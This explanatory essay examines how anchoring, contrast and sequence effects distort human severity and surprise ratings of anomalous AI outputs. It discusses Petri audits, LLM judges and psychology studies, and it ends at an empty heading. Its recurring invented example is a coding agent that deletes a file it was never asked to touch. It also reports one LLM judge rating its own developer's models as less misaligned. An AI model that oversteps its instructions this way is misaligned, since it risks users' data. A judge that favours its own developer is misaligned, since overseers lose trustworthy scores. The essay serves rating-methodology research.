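# Anchoring and contrast effects in human ratings of anomalous AI model outputs

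## Deciding what an anomaly rating should measure

Anchoring and contrast effects are shifts in a person's judgement of one thing caused by other things the person has seen, been told or been led to expect. They matter when people review AI models because developers and outside testers ask reviewers to score anomalous outputs, which are outputs that depart from what people meant or expected the model to do. The developers and testers then use the scores to decide which outputs to investigate first or whether a new model behaves worse than the last. If a score changes with the reviewer's expectations or with the outputs reviewed earlier, the decisions based on it change too.

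In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to tidy a project folder. The agent sorts the files into subfolders. It also deletes one file that the user never asked it to touch, and reports the deletion in its closing message. A reviewer reads the record and has to enter a number from 0 to 10.

The rating depends first on what the form asks for. Severity is how bad the anomaly is, judged by its nature and possible consequences. To rate it, the rater will want to know whether a backup exists and whether the file was a stray log or the only copy of the accounts. The agent's open report lowers the severity, since the user can still act on it. Surprise is how far the output departs from what the rater expected, so it depends as much on the rater as on the output. Someone who has watched this agent delete stray files all week may enter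 a 2 where a newcomer enters an 8, even though both have read the record correctly.

A form might also ask how rare such behaviour is, but a single record can hardly show this. The reviewer has to rely on prevalence, the share of anomalous outputs among all the outputs she sees. If someone has filled her queue with suspicious cases, that share is a poor guide to how often agents delete files in ordinary use. It is easier to judge from the record how far the agent strayed from its instructions. Deleting files is arguably covered by an instruction to "tidy", but would violate "move the files, delete nothing".

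An output's severity and its surprisingness can easily differ. If an agent known for deleting files destroys the only copy of the accounts, the result is very severe but unsurprising. Reviewers may also see an agent leave every file intact but name the subfolders after opera characters, which is startling and harmless. If the only question on the form is "how anomalous is this?", each reviewer has to decide which quality to rate, and some of the disagreement in the results will come from different interpretations of the question.

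### Two rating exercises in use

Petri is an open-source tool for auditing language models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the post that introduced it, describes how an auditor model tests a target model in a conversation, inventing the user and the tools. A third language model, the LLM judge, scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, and researchers filtered the transcripts by score and read those that looked most interesting. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company had handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* now lists 38 built-in dimensions.

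Safety Research's *Scorer*, a documentation page for the judge, defines "concerning" as the target doing something "concretely concerning or dangerous", "needs attention" as anything that warrants attention for any reason, and "unprompted initiative" as unexpected initiative. On most dimensions a higher number is worse. The deleted file would probably earn points on all three, but its score for unprompted initiative would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) attributes the low scores of OpenAI's GPT models on this dimension to how rarely they take "surprising high-impact actions" that nobody requested. That description combines surprise, impact and distance from instructions. A reviewer who sorts by this score therefore cannot tell whether a 6 for the folder agent means a startling but trivial deletion or a predictable but harmful one.

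Anthropic also noticed, anecdotally, that model judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even though the rubric explicitly ruled this out, apparently because something else in it seemed worth flagging. Adding extra dimensions such as "needs attention" helped. Nobody in that work tested this with people, but a separate box for "this was strange" is an easy precaution on a human rating form, because it gives reviewers less reason to record the strangeness under severity.

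*Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) examines what a language model writes when it has no task and simply continues its own text, and whether interrupting it every few hundred tokens (words or word fragments) with the opening of a new subject makes its writing more surprising. An LLM judge supplied most of the scores. As a check, three freelance human raters scored 63 passages for surprise and coherence, each on a 0–10 scale, with the preceding text in view. One was a native reader with professional editing experience, one a native or bilingual speaker, and one an advanced non-native reader with graduate training in language. They knew that a language model had written the passages, but they did not know the hypotheses or which passages came from interrupted runs.

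On the surprise scale, 0 stood for an "obvious continuation" of the earlier text and 10 for something "genuinely startling yet not random". Average ratings ran from 1.5 for text that the model had continued without help to 6.5 for text with an interruption every 300 tokens, so the raters clearly noticed a difference. But the top label combines surprise with a second condition, that the text not be random. Gibberish may be wholly unexpected and still fail that condition, so a reviewer would not know where on this scale to put an agent that issued a string of meaningless commands. The passages were also mostly fiction, in which an unexpected turn can be a merit, and Ono Filho did not ask how bad anything was. The ratings are therefore evidence about how people use a surprise scale on machine-written text, but not about how they grade an agent's mistakes.

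### Felt surprise and surprisal

So far, surprise has meant a person's reaction. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a particular language model assigns to a continuation *c* after a given beginning *p*, so it depends only on the text and the model.

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

If a model gives the delete command a probability of 1 in 100 at the point where the agent issued it, the command's surprisal is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Surprisal can be computed without anyone reading the record, and a different model would give a different number.

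Surprisal is an imperfect stand-in for human ratings, though a computer can produce it for millions of outputs. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) compared it with people's sense of what is likely. They wrote 70 beginnings of everyday events and gave each a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending, such as baking a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. Fifty people answered "How likely is it for someone to…?" on a slider that the researchers coded from 0 to 100. The mean ratings were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones and 4.2 for inconceivable ones, and the last two sets of ratings were statistically indistinguishable. But all five neural language models in the study assigned higher surprisal to the inconceivable endings than to the impossible ones.

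So surprisal and human ratings agree over most of the range but diverge for the strangest events, which make up much of what an anomaly review examines. The participants rated likelihood, not how surprised they felt, and ratings of felt surprise may not level off at the same point. When a separate group of 149 people sorted the same phrases into categories, they labelled 83% of the inconceivable items "nonsense" and 63% of the impossible ones "impossible". People can therefore tell the two apart even though the likelihood ratings didn't show the difference, and other rating scales may miss distinctions in the same way.

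Ono Filho's work contains a second hint that unusual wording and surprise are different. A sampling method that favoured less expected words raised the share of four-token sequences absent from one model's training data from 21.5% to 45.5%. In separate runs, the same kind of sampling made no detectable difference to an LLM judge's surprise scores. But with ten texts per condition, those runs could have missed an effect of half a point.

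### What moves a rating

A context effect is a change in a rating caused by something other than the output being rated. A sequence effect is a context effect caused by the items the rater scored just before. An anchor is a number, example or description that serves as a starting point or comparison for a judgement. Assimilation is a shift of the rating towards the anchor, the expectation or the previous item, and contrast is a shift away from it.

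Suppose the reviewer would give the deleted file a 5 for severity if she saw it alone, but she first reads a record in which another agent wiped an entire disk. If she then gives the deleted file a 3, that is contrast, and if she gives it a 7, that is assimilation. Both are plausible. Assimilation–contrast theory is one attempt to explain when each occurs, and it predicts that ratings move towards nearby anchors and away from distant ones.

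Some anchors are deliberate. A rating guide may include the wiped disk as a reference example, an output shown with an agreed score to illustrate a point on the scale. Rating software can also introduce anchors. Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*, the reference page for Petri's code, describes a default viewer that shows human reviewers the transcripts with the highest "concerning" scores first, with the machine's score beside each one.

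A reviewer's rating of a deleted file can drop from 5 to 3 alongside a wiped disk for two reasons. The deletion may seem less serious by comparison, which may also make her slower to raise the alarm. Or she may think it is just as bad as before, but have given the wiped disk a 9 and lowered her other ratings to make room, so that only her use of the scale has changed. Range–frequency theory, which relates an item's rating to its place in the set shown, can describe the resulting ratings but doesn't determine which change occurred. The distinction matters because a change in scale use undermines comparisons between scores but may not affect the reviewer's decisions. One way to look for it is to ask a question that doesn't use the scale, such as whether she would stop the agent, although her threshold for acting can also shift.

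Raters also differ before any context affects their scores. A study has to separate the severity of an output from rater harshness, which is a rater's stable tendency to score higher or lower than others. In Ono Filho's study, three raters scored the same 63 passages for surprise, and their mean scores ranged from 3.4 to 6.1. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.30. Ono Filho attributes the low alpha to raters calibrating the scale differently. That can explain only part of the disagreement, because rank correlations ignore such differences and still ranged from 0.25 to 0.71 between pairs of raters. At least one pair therefore also disagreed considerably about which passages were more surprising.

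Hiring more raters helps with some of this and not with the rest. As a rough model, write the score that rater *j* gives to output *i* as

r_ij = s_i + h_j + c_i + e_ij

where s_i is the severity of the output, h_j the rater's harshness, c_i a shift that the context produces in every rater, and e_ij random error. When *n* raters score the output, the random part of their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = 2 that is 1 point for four raters and 0.2 for a hundred. Harshness averages out in the same manner if the raters are a fair sample. The shared shift c_i does not shrink at all. If every rater reads the wiped disk first and marks the deleted file down by 2, the average of a hundred raters is still 2 points too low, and looks very precise. Ono Filho's three raters all read the passages in one fixed random order, so any pull from a neighbouring passage could sit in all three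 sets of scores, and a fourth rater with the same pack would have repeated it.

The LLM judges in that study show that raters can agree closely while sharing an error. Under the first protocol, some passages contained a sentence that the experimenter had inserted, and the judge attributed the resulting surprise to the model. A judge from a second developer rescored 140 passages cut under that protocol, and its surprise scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the first judge's. Ono Filho discovered that the inserted sentences had inflated the scores only after cutting new passages without them. In the paper's words, "Repeatability is not validity." The error in that study came from the material, but an error caused by a neighbouring item can raise agreement in the same way if raters share it.

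### What "exaggerated" is measured against

A rating can be called exaggerated only by comparison with some other value. An experiment might show one group a deleted file after a wiped disk, and another group the same deleted file after a run of uneventful records. If the second group rates the deletion as more severe, context has affected the ratings, but the difference doesn't show whether the second group overstated the severity or the first understated it. Researchers can determine this only by comparing the ratings with a benchmark severity, a score obtained separately and without the context under test.

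The simplest benchmark is the average score from other raters who see the deleted-file record alone, or first in their queue, and answer the same question on the same scale. This average is free of the context being tested, but it still reflects the raters' own expectations. A panel with more time, written criteria and access to the surrounding facts can produce a better benchmark but costs more. Anthropic advises Petri's users to calibrate the judge against a small set of manually reviewed transcripts, which could also serve as a benchmark if the reviewers had not already seen the judge's scores. Actual consequences, such as whether the user recovered the file and how many hours that took, are also useful evidence. They cannot replace the score, because severity covers possible consequences, and the deletion was unsafe even if the user happened to have a backup.

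An LLM judge's score is a weak benchmark on its own. Anthropic warns that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms. When it compared five judges, o4-mini tended to answer either 1 or 10, and GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* therefore tells users to look at differences between runs and to rerun every side of a comparison if they change the rubric. The question must also stay the same when the benchmark comes from human raters, because answers to "how harmful?" cannot show that answers to "how concerning?" are inflated.

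Surprise has no benchmark of this kind, because a rater who expected something else isn't wrong. The nearest substitute is the rater's own forecast. Before opening the record, she can estimate how likely an agent with these instructions is to delete a file. If she then gives the deletion a 2 for surprise, the rating is accurate for an estimate of one in two but inconsistent with an estimate of one in a thousand, and the inconsistency would need explaining.

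## Choosing which outputs raters see, and in what order

A reviewer usually works through a batch of outputs, and both the contents of the batch and their order can change her ratings. The spread of outputs in the batch affects how she uses the scale, and the output she has just scored can shift her next score in either direction. Shuffling the batch helps with the effect of the previous output, but not with the effect of the batch as a whole.

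### How the batch changes a rating

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge an item by its distance from a typical item, which they work out from what they have experienced so far. He called this reference point the adaptation level. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write the idea as

J_i = k × (S_i − S̄)

where J_i is the judgement of item *i*, S_i its actual size or severity, S̄ the average item and k a constant that fits the judgements to the response scale. The formula therefore predicts contrast: the worse the other records, the milder a deleted file looks.

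Only the average matters in this formula. Allen Parducci's range–frequency theory, which he developed in the 1960s, takes account of the whole distribution. It starts from two habits. People match the ends of the scale to the mildest and most severe items in the set, and they also try to use every part of the scale about equally often. Matching the ends makes a judgement depend on the item's position in the range:

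R_i = (S_i − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

Spreading the answers evenly makes it depend on the item's rank, counted from the mildest of N items:

F_i = (rank_i − 1) / (N − 1)

The final judgement is a compromise:

J_i = w × R_i + (1 − w) × F_i

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Laboratory estimates are often close to 0.5, though w rises when the presentation draws attention to the ends of the range.

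Suppose a file deletion has a benchmark severity of 40 out of 100, and a reviewer with w = 0.5 rates it from 1 to 10. The rating is 1 + 9 × J, which converts a judgement J between 0 and 1 to that scale. The table shows the predicted rating of the same deletion in three batches of six outputs. All the numbers are invented.

| Severities in the batch | Position in the range | Rank position | Judgement | Rating |
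|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 20, 25, **40**, 90 | 30/80 = 0.375 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.5875 | 6.3 |
| 10, **40**, 70, 75, 80, 90 | 30/80 = 0.375 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.2875 | 3.6 |
| 10, 15, 20, 25, **40**, 50 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.775 | 8.0 |

The batches in the top two rows both run from 10 to 90, so the deletion sits at the same point in both ranges. Its rating differs by 2.7 points only because one batch contains a single worse output and the other contains four. The bottom row is the top row with the 90 replaced by a 50. The deletion is still the second-worst output, but it is now three quarters of the way up the range, and its rating rises to 8.0.

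Helson's formula puts the three ratings in the same order, because the batches average 33, 61 and 27. The two theories' predictions differ for a batch such as 20, 25, 30, 40, 42, 43. Its average is also 33, so Helson's formula gives the deletion the same rating as in the top row. Range–frequency theory predicts 7.6 instead of 6.3, because 40 is now close to the top of the range.

The theory predicts that an improved model can get worse ratings than its predecessor if separate reviewers rate each one. Suppose the top row shows six outputs from an old version of an agent, and the bottom row shows its successor's outputs on the same tasks. The successor did better on one task and equally well on the other five, but its predicted average severity is 5.1, compared with 4.6 for the old version, because its reviewers stretch the scale over a narrower range. Putting both sets of outputs in one queue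 avoids this, because every output then has the same context.

These predictions assume that the reviewer compares each output only with the rest of the batch, and that she knows the whole batch before she starts. In practice she remembers other agents, and she has to rate the early outputs before she knows how bad the batch will get. If the output of severity 90 comes last, she may already have given the deleted file a 9, leaving only one point for something far worse. A few practice records that cover the range would let her settle on a scale before her scores count.

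### Tests with payments and synthetic voices

Tripp and Brown tested the formulas by giving 40 students a series of 69 credit payments, one card at a time, and asking them to rate their satisfaction with each payment from 1 to 7. Every student received 966 credits in total, an average of 14 a card. Half the students received mostly payments towards the top of the range, with occasional low ones, and the other half received mostly payments towards the bottom, with occasional high ones. Helson's formula predicts equal satisfaction because the averages were equal. The mean ratings were 4.49 for the mostly high payments and 3.77 for the mostly low ones, a difference in the direction that range–frequency theory predicts.

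When Tripp and Brown fitted the models to each of the 37 students they kept in the analysis, the full range–frequency formula did best for 21, a formula with range alone for eight, and one with rank alone for the other eight. In a separate comparison with range–frequency theory, Helson's formula did better for 16 of the 37. A formula that fits a panel's averages may therefore describe only some of its reviewers.

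The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't indicate how large the shift would be in anomaly review, because the students rated their satisfaction with payments of a stated size, while a reviewer has to work out how severe a deletion is. When the students rated their total reward at the end, the two groups hardly differed (4.91 and 4.93). In a second experiment, in which participants did not rate each payment along the way, those who received the mostly high sequence were more satisfied overall. A reviewer's closing verdict on an agent may therefore differ from the average of her individual scores, and may depend on whether she had to give those scores at all.

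Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, varied which model outputs raters heard. In an older listening test, listeners had rated samples from 187 sources, mostly text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Cooper and Yamagishi ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 of these sources. No sample from the top 11 had received a 1 in the older test, but new listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points.

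The listeners' scores still bunched towards the top of the scale, so they kept some sense of how good the voices were in absolute terms, and a calculation that treats the batch as the only context will overstate the shift. Part of the 1.28 points may also be unrelated to the batch. Cooper and Yamagishi picked the systems for their high scores in the older test, and a system that scored well partly by luck tends to do worse the next time. They suspected that this system's old ranking was unreliable. But each old average came from about 300 ratings, so chance errors in the ratings are unlikely to account for a whole point.

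Narrowing the batch also made it easier to tell similar sources apart. Among the top 11 sources, the older test had found only two pairs with a statistically significant difference, and the new test found 25. Teams that want to distinguish near-equals should therefore rate them together, without much weaker ones. To compare scores across sessions, they should keep the spread of quality the same in each batch.

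Keeping the mix of outputs the same gets harder as models improve. Cooper and Yamagishi point to Tacotron 2, a speech system whose average score was 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in results from 2022. The listeners, sentences and scales differed, so the three scores aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with a fixed system scoring lower as the systems rated alongside it improve. Severity scores could drift in the same way. Once agents stop wiping disks, a deleted file may be the worst outcome in the batch, and raters could score it as more severe even though deletions are no more harmful than before.

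### The output just before

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for the influence of the previous item in four existing datasets of answers from online workers. They fitted the model

Y_i,t = β0 + β1 × Y_i,t−1 + β2 × Gold_t + η

where Y_i,t is the answer that worker *i* gives to item *t*, Y_i,t−1 is the same worker's answer to the item before, Gold_t is a benchmark for the current item and η is random error. For three datasets the benchmark was an expert's answer. If workers judge each item on its merits, β1 should be zero. A positive value indicates assimilation, and a negative one indicates contrast or something that resembles it.

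The largest dataset contained ratings of machine translations from Spanish into English. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well each translation captured the meaning of a reference translation. The items came in 12 packs of 100, and at least 15 workers rated each pack, all in the same order. Mathur and colleagues rescaled each worker's scores to remove differences in harshness and spread. They found assimilation. Among good workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher went with a current score 0.03 standard deviations higher (β1 = 0.030). For workers who failed the quality checks, β1 was 0.192. Among good workers, β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of a pack to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still settling on a scale at the start.

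In two tasks with only two possible answers, workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time were less likely to give an answer they had just given. One task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and the other was to decide which of two events had happened first. For these workers, β1 was −0.169 for the sentences and −0.567 for the events. The events figure means that having just given an answer multiplied the odds of giving it again by about 0.57, which would reduce a 50% chance to 36%. For all workers together, neither coefficient was significant, and the paper reports the one for events inconsistently, as +0.198 in its table but as a small negative value in its text. Mathur and colleagues suspect that workers who gave the same answer throughout masked the negative dependence.

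The negative dependence could come from contrast or from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical outcomes is due to end. A reviewer who has just flagged two outputs may hesitate over a third because three in a row seems unlikely. Under either explanation, yes-or-no flags could err in the opposite direction from slider ratings. How strongly reviewers expect answers to alternate presumably depends on how rare they think anomalies are.

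In the fourth dataset, where workers rated the emotion in news headlines from 0 to 100, Mathur and colleagues found no reliable dependence between successive ratings among the better workers. Each worker rated six emotions and the overall tone of a headline before moving to the next, so other questions separated any two ratings of anger. Asking several questions about each output might protect severity ratings in the same way, but the dataset was small and was not designed to test this.

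The most useful result for anomaly review is that averaging several workers' scores only partly removed the order effect. Mathur and colleagues sorted the translations by whether the previous item had received a low, middling or high score. With one worker per item, translations after a high-scoring item scored 0.18 standard deviations above those after a low-scoring one. Averaging five workers reduced the gap to 0.14, and averaging fifteen reduced it only to 0.12, because the workers had all read the items in the same order and shared most of the error. On a 0–10 severity form where a reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations is 0.3 points, which is small but could reverse the order of two outputs with similar scores.

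The true effect could be smaller or larger. The comparison of the three groups does not control for the quality of the current translation, so a chance run of good translations in one of the fixed orders would look like assimilation. The regression does control for quality, but its benchmark for the translations is the average rating from workers who saw them in the same order. Any bias that order caused in all of their ratings is already in the benchmark, so the coefficient of 0.03 may be too low.

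Mathur and colleagues did not expect this bias to change the ranking of translation systems, because each system's outputs were randomly distributed through the packs and its score was averaged over many sentences. But they warned against relying on the scores of individual translations, for instance in error analysis. Much anomaly review is error analysis, because someone has to decide what to do about a particular deletion.

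Three of these datasets date from 2008 and the translations from a 2013 evaluation, long before today's language models. Workers can also judge a sentence in seconds, whereas an agent's record may take many minutes to read, and the influence of the previous score could fade in that time. More recently, Beck and colleagues (2024), cited in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), reported order effects in the labelling of hate speech and offensive language. That task is closer to severity rating than judging translations is, because annotators decide whether a text is objectionable, but they still label the text itself rather than the possible consequences of an agent's action.

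One annotator in the Estonian project reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, and thought they were giving the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise would have. This is a contrast effect, whereas the translation workers showed assimilation. The annotator was reacting to a run of texts, which may change a rater's sense of what is typical more than a single text does.

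### The previous score and the previous output

A regression on the previous score mixes two possible influences. A severe output tends to get a high score, so a reviewer who has just dealt with one has both read about something severe and entered a high number. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, tried to separate the two by including both in the model:

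R_t = β0 + β1 × S_t + β2 × R_t−1 + β3 × S_t−1 + ε

Here R is the participant's own rating and S is the item's value. For faces, S was the average rating from a separate group of people, so it corresponds to a benchmark severity. Twenty-five women rated the attractiveness of each of 80 male faces twice, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 8. The standardised coefficient was +0.21 for the previous rating and −0.11 for the previous face. Ratings therefore moved towards the number the participant had just entered and away from the attractiveness of the face she had just seen. When 28 other women rated ringtones, the coefficients were +0.17 and −0.09.

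The effects of the previous rating and the previous face almost cancelled out. In rating points, the average coefficients for faces were 0.213 for the previous rating and −0.226 for the previous face. Participants gave about 1.09 points more for each extra point of a face's benchmark value. A previous face that was one point more attractive therefore raised the current rating by 0.213 × 1.09, or 0.23 points, through the previous rating, and lowered it by 0.23 points directly. An analyst who tested only whether a face's attractiveness affected the next rating would have found almost no effect.

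A simpler explanation for such a close cancellation, which these coefficients cannot rule out, is that participants drift between generous and strict spells and the previous face has no influence at all. A rating higher than a face usually gets would then suggest a generous spell, so the next rating would tend to be high too. The regression would give a positive coefficient for the previous rating and a negative one of matching size for the previous face, even though nobody had compared one face with another.

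A further experiment by Huang and colleagues counts somewhat against drift as the whole explanation. Participants rated alternating faces and ringtones aloud. Ratings of faces still moved towards the score given to the preceding ringtone (coefficient 0.07), but there was no sign of a push away from the ringtone itself (−0.002). General drift in generosity should have made that second coefficient negative too, though only a small one. They conclude that the push arises in perception and that the pull comes from using the last answer as an anchor. Pressing the same key again may add to the pull, since the pull was weaker when participants rated faces aloud (0.16 instead of 0.21), a difference just short of conventional significance.

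If they are right, the pull is more likely than the push to carry over to anomaly review. A reviewer reads a record and reasons about it, so the visual system's response after an attractive face is a poor guide to how she will rate the record that follows a wiped disk. But she does enter one score after another, as the participants did. If she mistakenly gives a harmless file rename a 7, that score may raise her next one, even though the rename wasn't severe.

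Other experiments also suggest that people's answers are pulled towards their previous answer. In *Serial dependence in estimates of the monetary value of coins*, people estimated how many coins they saw or what the coins were worth. When the analysis included only the previous display, estimates seemed to move towards it. When the analysis also included the previous response, estimates moved towards that response and away from the previous display. An analysis that leaves out one of the two can therefore get the direction of the other's effect wrong.

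Gallagher and Benton (2024), in *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*, separated the effects of the previous pattern and the previous answer experimentally rather than by regression. Seventeen people saw a tilted pattern and then rotated two dots to reproduce its angle. Whenever an answer was wrong by 10 to 30 degrees, the computer set the next pattern's angle halfway between the last pattern and the last answer. For example, after a pattern at 0 degrees and an answer of 20, the next pattern was at 10. Answers then leaned towards the previous answer, not the previous pattern. Because the two lay on opposite sides of the new pattern, the design could not show whether the previous pattern also pushed answers away, as Gallagher and Benton acknowledge.

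Some evidence suggests that anchoring and contrast effects can be negligible when the items have little in common. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, compared repeated beauty ratings of images shown in the same order with repeated ratings of images shown in different orders. If earlier images affect a rating, changing the order should make the two rounds differ more. With varied images of animals, objects, people and scenes, it did not. They also concluded that a rating did not depend on the beauty of the other images in a varied set, which is hard to reconcile with range–frequency theory. By analogy, a queue that mixes coding agents, travel agents and medical chatbots may be less prone to these effects than a hundred runs of the same folder-tidying task. But a comparison of variances could miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which accounts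 for only about 4% of the variance in ratings.

### Giving each rater a different order

Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each worker. With a shared order, the context shift c_i in the rating model survives averaging. With separate orders the shift depends on the rater as well as the output, because each rater has read something different just before:

r_ij = s_i + h_j + c_ij + e_ij

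Suppose these shifts are upward after some outputs and downward after others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a 0–10 scale. When 25 raters score the deleted file after 25 different outputs, the shifts largely cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25, or 0.1. If all 25 raters follow the same order, the standard deviation stays at 0.5. Shuffling keeps raters from all making the same error, but it does not make the score more accurate when only one rater scores the file.

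An average over many outputs needs fewer raters than a score for a single output. When one rater scores 100 outputs from an agent in random order, a different neighbouring output shifts each score, and the average shift has a standard deviation of roughly 0.05. The rater's harshness does not average out, but it affects two agents equally if she rates both. A team can compare the average severity of two agents from one rating per output, provided that the agents' outputs are mixed together and the same people rate both. One rating per output is not enough to decide whether a particular deletion deserves a 5 or a 6.

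Shuffling cancels order effects only if the upward and downward shifts balance. If seeing a wiped disk lowers the next score by 2 points and no output raises the next score, shuffling spreads the loss evenly over the batch without removing it. Comparisons within the batch stay fair, but the scores as a whole are slightly too low, which matters when a team uses a fixed cut-off, such as investigating everything rated 7 or above.

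If the software can't shuffle the outputs for each rater, adding a second order that reverses the first helps. Each output then follows a different one, and any steady drift over the session cancels out. A reviewer who works alone can rescore some outputs on another day in a new order. Pombo and colleagues found that memory of earlier ratings had little effect on repeated ratings when a set had nine or more images, although a reviewer may remember an output in which the model wiped a disk better than a photograph.

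Shuffling is a routine precaution in recent work on model outputs. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people score model responses in random order to limit order and anchoring effects. They waited about a week or more before scoring the same dataset on a different scale, and saw the responses in a new order. The paper does not measure how much this precaution helps.

*AMEL* (2026) compares different orders, but with LLM judges instead of people. Three small models judged 21 items in a single conversation, so each could see its own earlier answers. One order put the clearly positive items first, then the ambiguous ones, then the clearly negative ones. The other interleaved items with expected "yes" and "no" answers. In the sorted order, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth item, which *AMEL* interprets as growing bias. That interpretation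 is doubtful, because an unbiased judge would also say "no" more often as more of the items warranted it.

When items were interleaved, answers did not drift with position, but they showed a clear overall shift towards "no" of 0.46 standard deviations. In the sorted arrangement, the shift was only 0.07 standard deviations and not significant. Order therefore changed the answers, but the interleaved answers were still biased. Developers can avoid this problem with LLM judges by starting a new conversation for each item, an option that human reviewers don't have.

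Shuffling a batch doesn't change which outputs are in it, so a batch with severities of 10, 15, 20, 25, 40 and 50 will still lack a 90. To keep scores comparable, the team can pool the outputs of all the agents under review and draw each rater's batch from the pool at random. If the raters must work on separate batches, the team can include a few of the same outputs in every batch to check whether the raters use the scale the same way.

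A sorted queue raises both problems. Petri's default transcript viewer puts the transcripts with the highest machine scores for "concerning" at the top, which helps reviewers find the worst cases quickly. But a reviewer who starts there and stops after 20 transcripts has seen only the severe end of the range. If nearly everything she has read is worse than the deleted file, she may give it a low score, like the 3.6 in the worked example. A colleague who also starts at the top will read the same transcripts and may make the same error. The team can use the sorted list to search for the worst cases, then collect severity ratings from a shuffled selection that also includes ordinary transcripts.

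## Testing whether small anomalies are understated and large ones overstated

A reviewer already has an expectation when she opens the first record in her queue, before she has any previous output to compare it with. Colleagues may have told her, for example, that the agent makes only trivial mistakes. Assimilation–contrast theory predicts that she will then score a slightly worse mistake too low, because it resembles what she expected, and a much worse one too high, because it stands out. If so, a team could overlook a problem while it is small and overreact once it is large.

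Psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s from experiments on lifted weights and political opinions, and marketing researchers later used it to explain how people judge disappointing products. Neither these experiments nor the later ones on health hazards, gymnasts and faces measured severity ratings of AI outputs, so the evidence for the claim about anomalies is indirect.

### Weights, opinions and products

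Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958), in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, asked six male students to lift hidden weights by pulling a handle and to rate each one from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). The six weights ran from 55 to 141 grams. In the first session, the students lifted only these weights, one at a time. In nine later sessions, they lifted an extra weight, the anchor, before each weight they rated, and the experimenter told them to call the anchor 6. Each of the nine sessions used a different anchor, from 141 to 347 grams. Each student gave 3,000 ratings in all.

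Without an anchor, the students used the six categories about equally often. When the anchor weighed 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the series, their ratings moved up towards it. More distant anchors tended to push the ratings down towards the light end. All six students showed this pattern, with minor variation. Two smaller experiments, with four and three students, put the anchors at the light end instead. Ratings moved towards anchors equal to the lightest weight or just below it, and away from more distant ones.

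Attraction occurred only when the anchor was at or very near the edge of the series. In the experiment with four students, for example, the lightest weight was 75 grams, and the lightest anchor to attract ratings was 71 grams. Sherif and colleagues call the range of assimilation "rather narrow". If severity ratings followed the same pattern, reviewers would understate only the anomalies that were barely worse than they expected.

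The experiment also differs from the reviewer's situation. Sherif and colleagues changed the anchor and kept the weights the same, whereas the reviewer's expectation is fixed and the outputs differ in their distance from it. The researchers reported how the ratings of the whole series shifted, so their results don't show whether ratings of weights close to the anchor shifted differently from ratings of weights far from it. The claim about small and large anomalies depends on such a difference.

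*Assimilation and contrast effects in reactions to communication and attitude change* (Hovland, Harvey and Sherif, 1957) applied the idea to opinions about prohibition in Oklahoma. Here the anchor is the listener's own position. According to the theory, listeners judge a view slightly different from their own to be closer than it is, and a very different view to be further away. This is more like anomaly review, because listeners bring their own anchor and the messages vary in their distance from it. But people often feel strongly about alcohol laws, and a reviewer may not care much whether her forecast about an agent was right.

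The theory also implies that a moderately different message should change people's minds more than an extreme one. *On the Relevance of Social Psychology* describes a review of laboratory experiments with conflicting results. In some, attitudes changed more the further the message was from the listener's own view. In others, the change was greatest at a moderate distance and then declined. So the switch did not appear reliably even for opinions, though these experiments measured how much people changed their minds, not where they judged the message to stand.

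The closest parallel to a reviewer who trusts an agent is a customer who trusts a product. Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, considered four psychological theories of how unmet expectations affect people's view of a product. He found that when performance falls too far short of high expectations, people may evaluate the product worse than they would if the gap were somewhat smaller. This result alone does not establish contrast, which requires a lower evaluation than people would give without any expectation. The expectation's influence might instead fade as the gap grows, leaving people with the judgement they would have made anyway.

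Research on customer satisfaction gives more support to assimilation. A meta-analysis in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, a Munich dissertation, indicates that people shift their satisfaction ratings towards what they expected. This fits the claim that small anomalies are understated. Contrast could still occur in a few extreme disappointments without changing the overall tendency, especially if most products perform roughly as expected.

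### Where "close enough" ends

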